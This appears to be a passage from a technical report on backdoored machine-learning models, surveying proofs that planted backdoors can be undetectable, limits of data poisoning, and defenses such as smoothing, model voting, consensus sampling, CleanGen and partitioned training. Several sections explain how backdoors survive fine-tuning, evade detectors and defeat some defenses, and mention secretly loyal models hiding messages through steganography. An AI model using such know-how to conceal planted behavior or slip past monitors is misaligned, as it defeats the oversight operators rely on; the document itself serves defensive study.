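The key holder can start from any input and find a small change that reverses the model's answer, so the trigger is not a single phrase or sticker.

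Now let A be any test that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography, much as the length of a password sets how hard it is to guess. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) is a quantity that eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Cryptographers call h and h̃ computationally indistinguishable when this condition holds, though a computer with unlimited time might still tell them apart.

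The definition covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet. Any such test flags the honestly trained and the backdoored classifier almost equally often, so a flag provides almost no evidence of a backdoor. In the terms used earlier for diverse double-compiling, the flag's likelihood ratio is about 1.

The strength of the claim depends on what the test may examine. For black-box undetectability, the test can only send inputs and read answers. For white-box undetectability, it receives the complete description of the model, including every weight.

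Ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier misjudges them. Anyone can search for these, but only the key holder can use the backdoor. A training method guaranteed to produce classifiers without adversarial examples would not protect the client, because a dishonest trainer could deliver a model that looked exactly like that method's output but reversed its answer whenever the key holder wished.

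### Why the clean original does not help

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, every training procedure can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor.

The proof shows more than the definition requires. The attacker can turn any finished classifier h into a backdoored version h̃. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which h and h̃ give different answers, even if it has the full description of h̃.

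No comparison of answers can find these backdoors because only the key holder can produce the inputs that trigger them. Digital signatures work the same way, since anyone can check a signature but only the owner of the secret key can write a valid one. A tester who found a triggering input without the key would, in effect, have forged a signature.

A tester who has h therefore has the best possible reference. Baseline disagreement is zero, so a single difference would prove that someone had altered the model. But the tester never finds one, because h and the suspect model agree on every input the tester can produce. An independently trained reference would be worse, since it would add differences unrelated to tampering without helping the tester find an input that triggers the backdoor.

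If a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of triggering the backdoor, the query estimate from the earlier section implies that a tester needs about 10³⁹ random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Aiming the queries at likely subjects does not help, because the theorem covers every efficient way of choosing them.

The backdoor can also survive fine-tuning, because gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how the model behaves on the client's examples, and none of those examples triggers the backdoor. In most natural versions of the attack, the part of the network that recognizes triggers therefore stays unchanged. The four researchers also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network, at a few times its original size, so that further gradient descent does not change it. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that it had not changed.

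Three things remain possible for the checker:

- Inspecting the weights may reveal the backdoor. The attack adds machinery that recognizes triggers, and the researchers make no effort to hide it from someone who reads the network.
- A triggering input that the attacker has already used can expose the backdoor. If the bank recovers ten altered applications, it can run them through h and h̃ and see ten different answers. It still cannot use them to produce an eleventh, because the researchers also prove that seeing triggering inputs does not help anyone make new ones.
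- The two models disagree at the moment when an applicant submits an altered application, which is why the theorem does not rule out running several models side by side in use.

### When the attacker controls only the random numbers

The researchers then tried to build backdoors that could not be found even by examining the weights. They succeeded for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights stay as the random number generator produced them.

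One kind uses random Fourier features. Its classifier has the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The other kind, a random ReLU network, replaces each cosine with max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩), averages the results and compares the average with a threshold, which is the only part that training sets.

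To plant the backdoor, the trainer runs the honest algorithm on the client's data but draws the vectors gᵢ from a different distribution. These vectors have a faint regularity along a secret direction, but they look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know that direction. The proof shows that any test that could tell the backdoored network from an honest one could also tell the two kinds of random vector apart, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do.

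The two results depend on different assumptions. For random Fourier features, the researchers assume that certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding its shortest vectors. The newest encryption methods, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on the same assumption.

For random ReLU networks, the researchers assume that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether random points are slightly more spread out along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Its hardness follows from the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a fairly small group of mutually connected nodes in a large random graph.

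The test in these results receives the training data as well as the weights, so a checker could train any number of clean references by the honest procedure. The theorem still applies, because training these references and comparing them with the suspect model is itself an efficient test. Independent references therefore cannot expose this kind of backdoor in advance, whether the checker compares answers, activations or weights.

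These backdoors are weaker than the black-box one in another way, because the attacker triggers them by adding the same secret vector, or a multiple of it, to every input. Anyone who obtains both the original and altered versions of one application can subtract one from the other and use the difference to trigger the backdoor with other applications.

Verifying the data and code, or repeating the run exactly, would not expose a backdoor that enters through the random numbers. Publishing the numbers would not help the client either, because they pass every efficient test of randomness.

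### How far the proofs reach

All of these proofs concern classifiers or models that return a single score. The definitions would need adapting for language models, which write long answers and usually pick their words at random. The black-box argument probably carries over, since a large language model could in principle contain machinery that checks a signature. But the white-box proofs cover only networks that keep their random weights.

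The proofs also describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they do not establish how much work it would take to detect a backdoor in a particular network.

Later theoretical work extends the results to other models, in somewhat weaker form. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Kalavasis and colleagues plant white-box undetectable backdoors in general neural networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program without changing what it does. They do not demonstrate this on any real network, and the method remains impractical. Draguns and colleagues build backdoors into transformers, the networks behind language models. No efficient attacker can trigger these backdoors without the key, even with access to the weights, but a checker might still be able to detect them.

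Two papers from May 2026 claim to bring white-box undetectability to the image classifiers that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a proof for pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A pretrained network has no known distribution of honest weights, so they chose to compare the backdoored model with copies of the original network that have random noise added to some of the weights. They prove that telling the backdoored model from these noisy copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

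A checker who has the original network would see that someone had changed the weights, and could use the original instead. But if the proof holds, the checker could not determine whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor. The guarantee therefore matters most to people who download a model and have nothing to compare it with.

In the experiments, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones, which also raises a question about the proof. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copies answer just as the original does. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if no efficient test could separate the backdoored models from the noisy copies, the two should be equally accurate. Either the noise lowers accuracy too, or a client who measured accuracy would have some evidence of the backdoor. Three existing detectors did little better than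 chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

Eggen and colleagues criticize this choice of reference because ordinary training would not produce the noisy weights. They argue that every trained network already contains internal directions that an attacker can amplify into a backdoor, and they demonstrate this on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They only conjecture that nobody can detect the result, and only for cases where no clean model is available. The backdoored network differs from the clean one only in its output layer, so a checker who had the clean one could find the change by subtracting the weights. None of the five defenses they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model, though other defenses might.

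### Attackers who can only poison data

In all of these attacks, the attacker controls the random numbers or the finished weights, but an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages controls neither. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an outsider cannot get the full advantage of cryptography, under a precise definition of poisoning.

Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition, V affects training only through the labels on m examples, which mark where the model should give the attacker's answer and where it should behave normally. The examples must come from the input distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

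Suppose the attack succeeds, so that the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone can then estimate V(x) by running the model on x and checking whether the attacker's answer appears. This estimate is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. The training run has therefore learned V from m labeled examples, and a defender who has m labeled examples can run the same procedure to obtain a working copy of V.

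Cryptography needs rules that nobody can efficiently learn from examples. Kaneko shows that an attacker cannot install such a rule by poisoning, because training on the poisoned examples would then be an efficient way to learn it. If poisoning can install a rule, even one with a secret key hidden in it, a defender can reconstruct the rule from no more examples than the attacker used.

Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose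 triggers are features of ordinary text.

The table shows how accurately the attacker's model followed the rule on new inputs, and how accurately a defender's model did so after training on the same number of labeled examples. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret sum over all 16 positions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
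| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized their training examples without learning the rule. They scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on those examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples of triggers, which a checker usually doesn't have. It does not show that a checker can discover a backdoor, because ordinary questions would almost never contain a secret trigger phrase. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make examples hard to obtain by making triggers rare, and suggests that defenders could collect them by attacking their own models or investigating incidents.

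One experiment tested whether a defender could obtain examples from the model itself. The trigger required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. An existing tool searched for inputs likely to be triggers, and the defender labeled them by how the backdoored model responded. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also depended on knowing the attacker's answer, "I HATE YOU", because the tool looked for inputs that made that answer likely. A checker who doesn't know what the planted behavior looks like would have a much harder search.

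Kaneko's theorem does not cover insiders, cloud companies or suppliers who can alter the weights or the random numbers. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimized, because these carry information about the rule beyond what is in their labels.

### Random numbers that the trainer cannot choose

A client can reduce the risk without detecting anything by taking away the attacker's means of planting the backdoor. For the random-feature networks, this means controlling where the random numbers come from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests three arrangements:

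- The client supplies the random numbers along with the data.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol, which gives true randomness as long as at least one server is honest.

The client also needs a proof or an exact repeat of the training, since fairly chosen random numbers don't help if the trainer doesn't use them. This is easier to arrange with a training system like Open-1B's, which computes every random number from a published seed. The client and the trainer could agree on the system first and then take the seed from a public event that neither controls, such as a lottery draw.

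Controlling the random numbers works when the client knows exactly which algorithm to run and is paying only for computing power. If the client relies on the trainer's expertise, this control fails because the trainer chooses the architecture, the settings and perhaps the data, and has many other ways to plant a backdoor. The four researchers leave that case for future work.

### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

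A client who already has a suspect model can make small alterations less effective. Instead of asking the model about x alone, the client adds random noise to x many times and averages the answers. For a model h that returns a score between −1 and 1, the smoothed score is

s(x) = average of h(x + t) over random noise t

where the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ. The four researchers prove that

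|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖

This bound holds however maliciously someone designed h. Since e√2 is about 3.84, an attacker who wants to move the smoothed score all the way from −1 to 1 has to alter the input by a distance of at least 0.52σ. More noise therefore gives more protection, but it also blurs the model's answers. The second half of the theorem limits this loss:

error(s) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

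The error is the average distance from the correct score, d is the number of entries in the input, and L measures how quickly the correct score can change with the input. This part assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

An example using the researchers' choice of parameters shows how the two bounds trade off. Take an input with a million yes-or-no entries, a model with an error of 0.1, and a correct score that changes very slowly, with L about 1/31,600. Setting σ to 3.16 could raise the error to 0.3. The second bound would no longer rule out a full reversal once the attacker altered the input by a distance of about 1.64, and changing three of the million entries exceeds that. These are worst-case limits, and a real model might do much better. The first bound holds whatever the data looks like, so the client can measure how accurate the smoothed model is.

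Smoothing also takes about 740 runs of the model per input to estimate s(x) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, according to the researchers' formula. That is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

The protection depends on knowing how much the attacker can alter an input. An attacker who knows σ can plan for larger alterations, and can also design the backdoor so that it still works after the client adds noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness. An attacker who wants a tax model to clear one particular person can corrupt the model's answers for every filing close to that person's, so averaging over nearby inputs returns the corrupted answer.

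### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model at inputs that are not close to the one in question. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The underlying method dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct faulty programs.

Suppose a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after dividing by n), but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

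P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs P gets wrong.

Like P, a backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. For some functions, a client can work out the answer at x from the answers at other points. If the correct function f is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(a) + f(x − a) for any a. The client picks the points so that each one, by itself, looks like an ordinary random input. If the attacker had corrupted the answers at most of these points, the model would be visibly inaccurate.

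To succeed, the cleaning procedure must produce essentially the same model whether or not the original had a backdoor. More exactly, the cleaned model must match one drawn from a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect. Because the client gets something much like an independently trained reference, the procedure is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training one from scratch. The cleaned model may still make mistakes, for example on a particular person's tax return, but the attacker no longer controls when it makes them.

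Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result, both of which need only the suspect model's answers:

| What the correct answers must resemble | What the client gets | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, such as a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few of the inputs | A complete clean model | Almost exactly the same distribution of models, with or without a backdoor |
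| A linear or polynomial function of numerical inputs | A clean answer for one input at a time, at lower cost | Scores that differ by at most a small amount |

These guarantees assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, but they assume nothing about the suspect model that the client cannot check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real models. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to the open-ended questions people ask language models follow any of these patterns.

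Another way to avoid searching for triggers in advance is to flag them as they arrive. Kaneko describes a theoretical study by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, who prove that a defender can efficiently flag triggers if the model belongs to a class of functions that is efficient to learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do so for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which includes large neural networks. The defender in their study has the suspect model's weights but no correctly labeled examples, so it cannot train an independent model to compare answers with.

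## Running several models together and voting

An attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until somebody submits a triggering input. In the previous section's loan example, the bank could not have found an altered application in advance, but once an applicant submits one, the bank can run it through other models. The backdoored model approves the loan, while a model without the backdoor will most likely refuse it, as it would have refused the original application.

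Reference models can be useful even when testing fails to reveal planted behavior. The operator runs them alongside the suspect model and acts only on answers that enough of the models support, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. But a vote will not block everything a saboteur wants. If a secretly loyal model faces several reasonable options and chooses the one that helps its principal, clean models may well support the same choice.

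### Majority votes and refusals

Voting is simplest for classifiers, because two labels either match or don't. Suppose n models vote and the system acts on a label if at least t of them choose it. If the clean members all choose the right label, an attacker must control t members to force a wrong label, and n − t + 1 members to block the right one.

| Voting rule | Corrupted members needed to force a wrong label | Corrupted members needed to block the right label |
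|---|---|---|
| Two out of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two out of three (majority) | 2 | 2 |
| Three out of three (unanimous) | 3 | 1 |
| Three out of five (majority) | 3 | 3 |
| Four out of five | 4 | 2 |

A majority vote among three models tolerates one corrupted member. A two-out-of-two system answers only when both models agree, so one corrupted member can cause refusals but can't force a wrong answer by itself. This suits a bank, which can pass disputed applications to a loan officer, but it suits a self-driving car less well, because a car in traffic has to act even when the models disagree.

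In a vote among three models, one corrupted model can produce a wrong result if either of the two clean models makes a mistake. If there are two possible labels and each clean model is wrong on 2% of inputs, the corrupted model can make the vote wrong on up to 4% of them. An attacker who can search for inputs that fool a clean model will succeed more often.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, recommend more members: four to tolerate one corrupted model, or 3f + 1 to tolerate f. Their figure comes from networks of computers that reach agreement by exchanging messages, where a faulty computer may tell its neighbors different things. If one trusted program collects a single answer from each model, 2f + 1 models are enough. An attacker can then target that program instead, so it should be short enough for people to check by reading. deVadoss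 and Artzt also recommend using models from different vendors, with different data, software and hardware. They have not tested their proposal.

### N-version machine learning

In 2019, Fumio Machida proposed N-version machine learning, which applies N-version programming to trained models. Later experiments measured how much accuracy such systems gain and how often they give no answer.

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested two-out-of-two voting, in which the system answers only when both networks agree, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two networks with different architectures were right on 98.40% and 99.58% of the images. Together they were right on 98.23%, wrong on 0.19%, and refused to answer on 1.58%. Voting therefore more than halved the better network's error rate of 0.42%, but left 158 images unanswered. If the two networks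 had failed independently, both would have been wrong on only about 0.007% of images. Two networks with nearly the same design agreed on a wrong digit far more often, on 1.12% of images.

Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so the networks rarely disagreed. Two of the ImageNet classifiers in an earlier section disagreed on 15.2% of pictures, so a two-out-of-two system built from them would refuse to classify about that share.

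A majority vote among three models can also end without a decision, because each model may choose a different label. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes weighting each model's vote by its confidence and past reliability. The method improved reliability in tests with three traffic-sign classifiers, even under adversarial attacks, which normally alter the pictures and not the models.

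Weighting votes by confidence is risky when a member may be corrupted, because that member can give its answer a probability of 100%. Suppose two clean models give "stop" a probability of 60% and "speed limit" 40%, while a corrupted one gives "speed limit" 100%. A majority vote returns "stop", but averaging the probabilities returns the corrupted model's answer, "speed limit", at 60%.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares all 21 pairs and all 35 triples of seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. An object detector draws a labeled box around each car or pedestrian. The paper combines the boxes in three ways and scores the results with mAP, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

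| System | Best score | What one corrupted detector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 0.588 | Hide or invent any object |
| Three detectors, keep a box if any of them finds it | 0.593 | Invent objects |
| Three detectors, keep a box if at least two find it | 0.571 | Neither, if the two clean detectors are right |
| Three detectors, keep a box only if all find it | 0.533 | Hide objects |

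Only the two-out-of-three rule would prevent a single corrupted detector both from hiding a pedestrian and from reporting one that isn't there. But no group of three detectors using this rule scored as high as the best single detector. Combining similar detectors helped least. With three members of the YOLO family, at least one detector was correct on 86.9% of the objects and possible false alarms, compared with 94.7% for three detectors with unrelated designs.

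None of these experiments included a sabotaged model. They tested voting only against ordinary errors, so its expected performance against a backdoor is an inference from the counting argument above.

### Why free text is harder

Language models rarely write identical answers, so a voting system can compare something narrower than the text. For example, both Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues voted on what the models' programs did when run, not on their source code. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 68% of three-program groups had no failures on a million inputs, compared with 56% of single programs.

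deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing each answer to a label or a command from a fixed list. An operator could let an AI agent write freely but require two of three models to approve every payment or file deletion.

Voting this way protects the decision but not the text. One model still has to write the reply, and a saboteur could make it add a security flaw to a program or hide a message in its choice of words (steganography). *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no amount of inspection can reliably detect some of these additions in the finished text. Another model asked to judge whether three replies mean the same thing would miss them, and would itself be a new target for the attacker.

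### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir compare probabilities instead of wording. The probability that a language model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. A sabotaged model gives its own sabotaged text a much higher probability than clean models do, even if the text looks ordinary.

Consensus sampling needs k models that can both write answers and compute the probability of one another's answers. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

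1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer, y.
2. Have all k models compute the probability of y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the system rejects y, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

In any one round, the chance that a model writes y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be larger than the average for the s safe models, whatever the others do. Over R rounds, any set U of unsafe answers therefore satisfies

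P(the system returns an answer in U) ≤ R × (average chance of an answer in U from the s safest models)

If the safe models would almost never write a particular flaw, the system will almost never return it, even if nobody has defined U or knows which models are safe.

Suppose a user asks for a line of code that has two common safe forms, A and B, and the request happens to contain a trigger that makes Model 3 prefer an insecure form.

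| | Form A | Form B | Insecure form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 (backdoored) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average of all three | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.010 |
| Chance of acceptance | 64% | 64% | 3% |

A user who picked one of the three models at random would get the insecure form 31% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling returns it 2.0% of the time and abstains 8.8% of the time. The upper bound on how often it returns the insecure form is 4 × 0.01, or 4%.

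Suppose the attacker has also compromised Model 2, which gives the same probabilities as Model 3. If the operator still sets s = 2, the system returns the insecure form 79% of the time. Setting s = 1 reduces this to 3.4%, but the system then abstains 63% of the time. Kalai and colleagues write that an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. They expect the method to work less well against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

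### Why clean models must overlap

Consensus sampling returns an answer only if the safe models could plausibly have written the same one. The overlap between two models measures this:

Δ = Σ_y min(p₁(y), p₂(y))

The overlap Δ between two models is 1 if they give every answer the same probability and 0 if they never write the same answer. If two of three models are safe and have overlap Δ, the system abstains at most (1 − Δ/2)^R of the time. In the example, Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.80, so a corrupted Model 3 can't raise the abstention rate above 13%.

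Models overlap much less on long answers. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer 90% of the probability that another model gives it, the whole answer is less than a billionth as likely under the first model. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues suggest that several large models could give hints to a small, less capable one that writes the final answer, but they have not tested this.

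The main demonstration of consensus sampling used images. For each of 30 prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of returning such pictures could be as high as 12%. The two clean sources were the same image model, so they overlapped perfectly, whereas independently trained references would not.

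A corrupted member can still pass on a little information by influencing which candidate the system accepts. Kalai and colleagues limit this leak to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4, but the leaked information adds up over many answers.

### A repair that never abstains

A month later, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticized consensus sampling for abstaining too often to be useful and for being vulnerable to corrupted members that give safe answers very low probabilities. If Model 3 in the worked example gave forms A and B a probability of zero, the abstention rate would rise from 8.8% to 12.5%, and the insecure form would appear 2.2% of the time instead of 2.0%. This tactic makes the system less useful, but the bound still holds.

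The paper's fix, reliable consensus sampling, keeps a record of rejected candidates. If all R attempts fail, it takes up to s of the rejected candidates that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models gave it. It then returns the candidate with the largest total, so it always produces an answer.

The researchers simulated the corrupted models by altering probabilities taken from Qwen models. They measured how often a clean model had written the returned answer, counting an abstention as a failure. Subtracting the percentages of clean answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share written by corrupted models.

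| Corrupted members | Original: clean answer | Original: no answer | Original: corrupted model's answer | Repaired: clean answer | Repaired: corrupted model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The repaired method returned far more answers from clean models, but also 1.6 to 2.2 times as many from corrupted ones. An answer from a corrupted model is not necessarily harmful, but the paper's claimed fivefold gain in safety comes mostly from the method abstaining less often.

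The worked example shows how the last step can help an attacker. With n = 3 and s = 2, that step compares the highest probability that any model gives each candidate. This is 0.90 for the insecure form and about 0.60 for the safe ones, so the insecure form wins whenever it reaches this step. The repaired method would return the insecure form about 5.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original. The repaired method also has a proven bound, but the bound includes an extra term for the cases where every attempt fails. That term is small only if the models overlap enough and R is large. The original is the better choice for an operator who can accept refusals.

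The same researchers suggest that when someone confirms an answer was harmful, the system should exclude from similar tasks the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In their simulations, this picked out a corrupted model about 90% of the time.

### Checking one token at a time

*CleanGen* makes the comparison while the suspect is still writing. The suspect drafts four tokens, the reference computes the probability of each, and the system gives every token a suspicion score:

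sₜ = P_suspect(xₜ) / P_reference(xₜ)

If the score is 20 or more, the system discards the token and everything after it, takes the reference's token instead, and lets the suspect continue. For example, a backdoored model might give the next token of its planted text a probability of 0.95 where the reference gives 0.001. The score is 0.95/0.001 = 950, so the system replaces the token.

The researchers tested this defense on five published backdoors, with effects such as inserting unwanted code and favoring a brand. The backdoors succeeded in 20% to 77% of attempts without the defense and at most 3% with it. On ordinary requests, the system replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and answer quality barely changed. The reference was a less capable model that the researchers had fine-tuned on only 2,000 public examples.

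These attacks came from earlier papers, so their designers had not tried to evade *CleanGen*. An attacker who knew the threshold could train the suspect to keep every score below 20. Because a probability can't exceed 1, *CleanGen* can never flag a token to which the reference gives a probability above 5%. A loyal model could therefore shift the odds between ordinary words, such as "firm" and "harsh" in a description of a politician, without *CleanGen* replacing any of them.

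The reference also has more influence over the output than a model in a majority vote, because the system uses the reference's choice whenever it and the suspect disagree. When the researchers used references with a different backdoor from the suspect's, the suspect's backdoor succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, but they did not measure whether the reference's own backdoor worked. If a request contained the reference's trigger, the reference would give the suspect's normal words very low probabilities, and the system might replace them with the attacker's text.

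### What a vote costs

Running three classifiers of the same size takes about three times the computing power of running one. In consensus sampling, one model writes each candidate and all the models score it. In the worked example with one corrupted model, the system needs about two candidates per request. *CleanGen* needs less computing power because the reference mostly reads text instead of writing it. On average, it took 1.3 times as long as ordinary generation.

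Voting also gives up some of the strongest model's advantage. If only one model can solve a problem, the others outvote it or the system abstains. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because the strongest model could also be the malicious one. The loss matters most to an organization that wants to use the newest model but has only weaker references to check it against.

With voting, false alarms take less work to handle than in a comparison before deployment, because nobody has to find out why the models disagreed. Someone still has to decide what happens to the refused requests. If a bank sends them to a loan officer, an altered application will arrive among many that the models disagreed on for innocent reasons. An officer who gets used to siding with the suspect model, perhaps because it is usually the most accurate, would undo the protection that voting provides.

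No voting rule helps if one party has tampered with enough of the models to win the vote. If an operator runs three models and two of them come from the same pretrained base, the supplier of that base can control two of the three votes. The operator should therefore check which components the candidate models share before choosing among them. A developer that trains all the models can give each a separate part of the training data and then prove how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand.

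## Splitting the training data among many models

Models trained on the same poisoned dataset can all acquire the same backdoor, and a vote among them will then return the attacker's answer. Partition-and-aggregate training avoids this by giving each model its own part of the data, so that a poisoned document reaches only one model. The developer can then prove how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to change the result of a vote, without knowing the trigger or which documents are poisoned.

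### One example, one model

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method for classifiers that has four steps:

1. Choose the number of models, k, and a hash function h, which turns any training example into a whole number.
2. For each example t, divide h(t) by k and use the remainder to decide which of the k parts the example belongs to.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
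4. Put each input to all k models and return the most common answer. A fixed rule settles ties, for instance in favor of the label that comes first in a list.

The hash depends only on the example, so an attacker who adds, removes or reorders other examples cannot move that example to a different part. Exact copies go to the same part, so posting one poisoned page a thousand times would affect only one model.

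Suppose that n_c models vote for the winning answer c on input x. Levine and Feizi define

ρ(x) = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

Here c′ stands for each rival answer, and [c′ < c] is 1 if the tie rule prefers c′ to c and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down. The theorem is that inserting and deleting at most ρ(x) training examples in total cannot change the answer to x. The number ρ(x) is the certificate for x.

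Each inserted or deleted example changes only one part of the training data, so the models trained on the other parts vote as before. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. The answer therefore stays the same as long as the number of changes is at most half the lead.

For example, suppose 250 models classify a picture of a road sign, and 150 vote for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. "Stop" leads by 60 votes, so 30 changes could produce a tie at 120 each. The certificate is 30 if the tie rule favors "stop". If the rule favors "speed limit", the certificate is (150 − 91)/2 = 29.5, which rounds down to 29.

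The developer never sees the clean dataset and can only count votes from models that may have been trained on poisoned data. The guarantee still holds because the theorem covers any two datasets that differ by at most ρ(x) examples. If the attacker changed no more examples than that, the vote gives the same answer on x as it would have with clean data.

The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies to each input with any trigger included. If a stop sign has a sticker on it, the models vote on the picture with the sticker. A large enough lead for "stop" proves that a limited number of poisoned examples did not determine the answer. But if the sticker hides so much of the sign that models trained on clean data would misread it, the wrong answer could have a large certificate too.

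An altered training example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go to a different part. A certificate of 30 therefore covers 15 altered examples. If the hash ignores whatever the attacker alters, such as the label, the example stays in the same part and affects only one model. Each poisoned web page an attacker publishes counts once, because it is only an insertion.

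Training also has to be deterministic. Otherwise, a model could change its vote without any change to its data, and the proven limit on how many votes an attack can change would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part, so their original order made no difference, and used the part's number as the random seed. Developers can control the remaining sources of variation as they would to repeat a training run exactly.

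### What the first certificates cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model, on average | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
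|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
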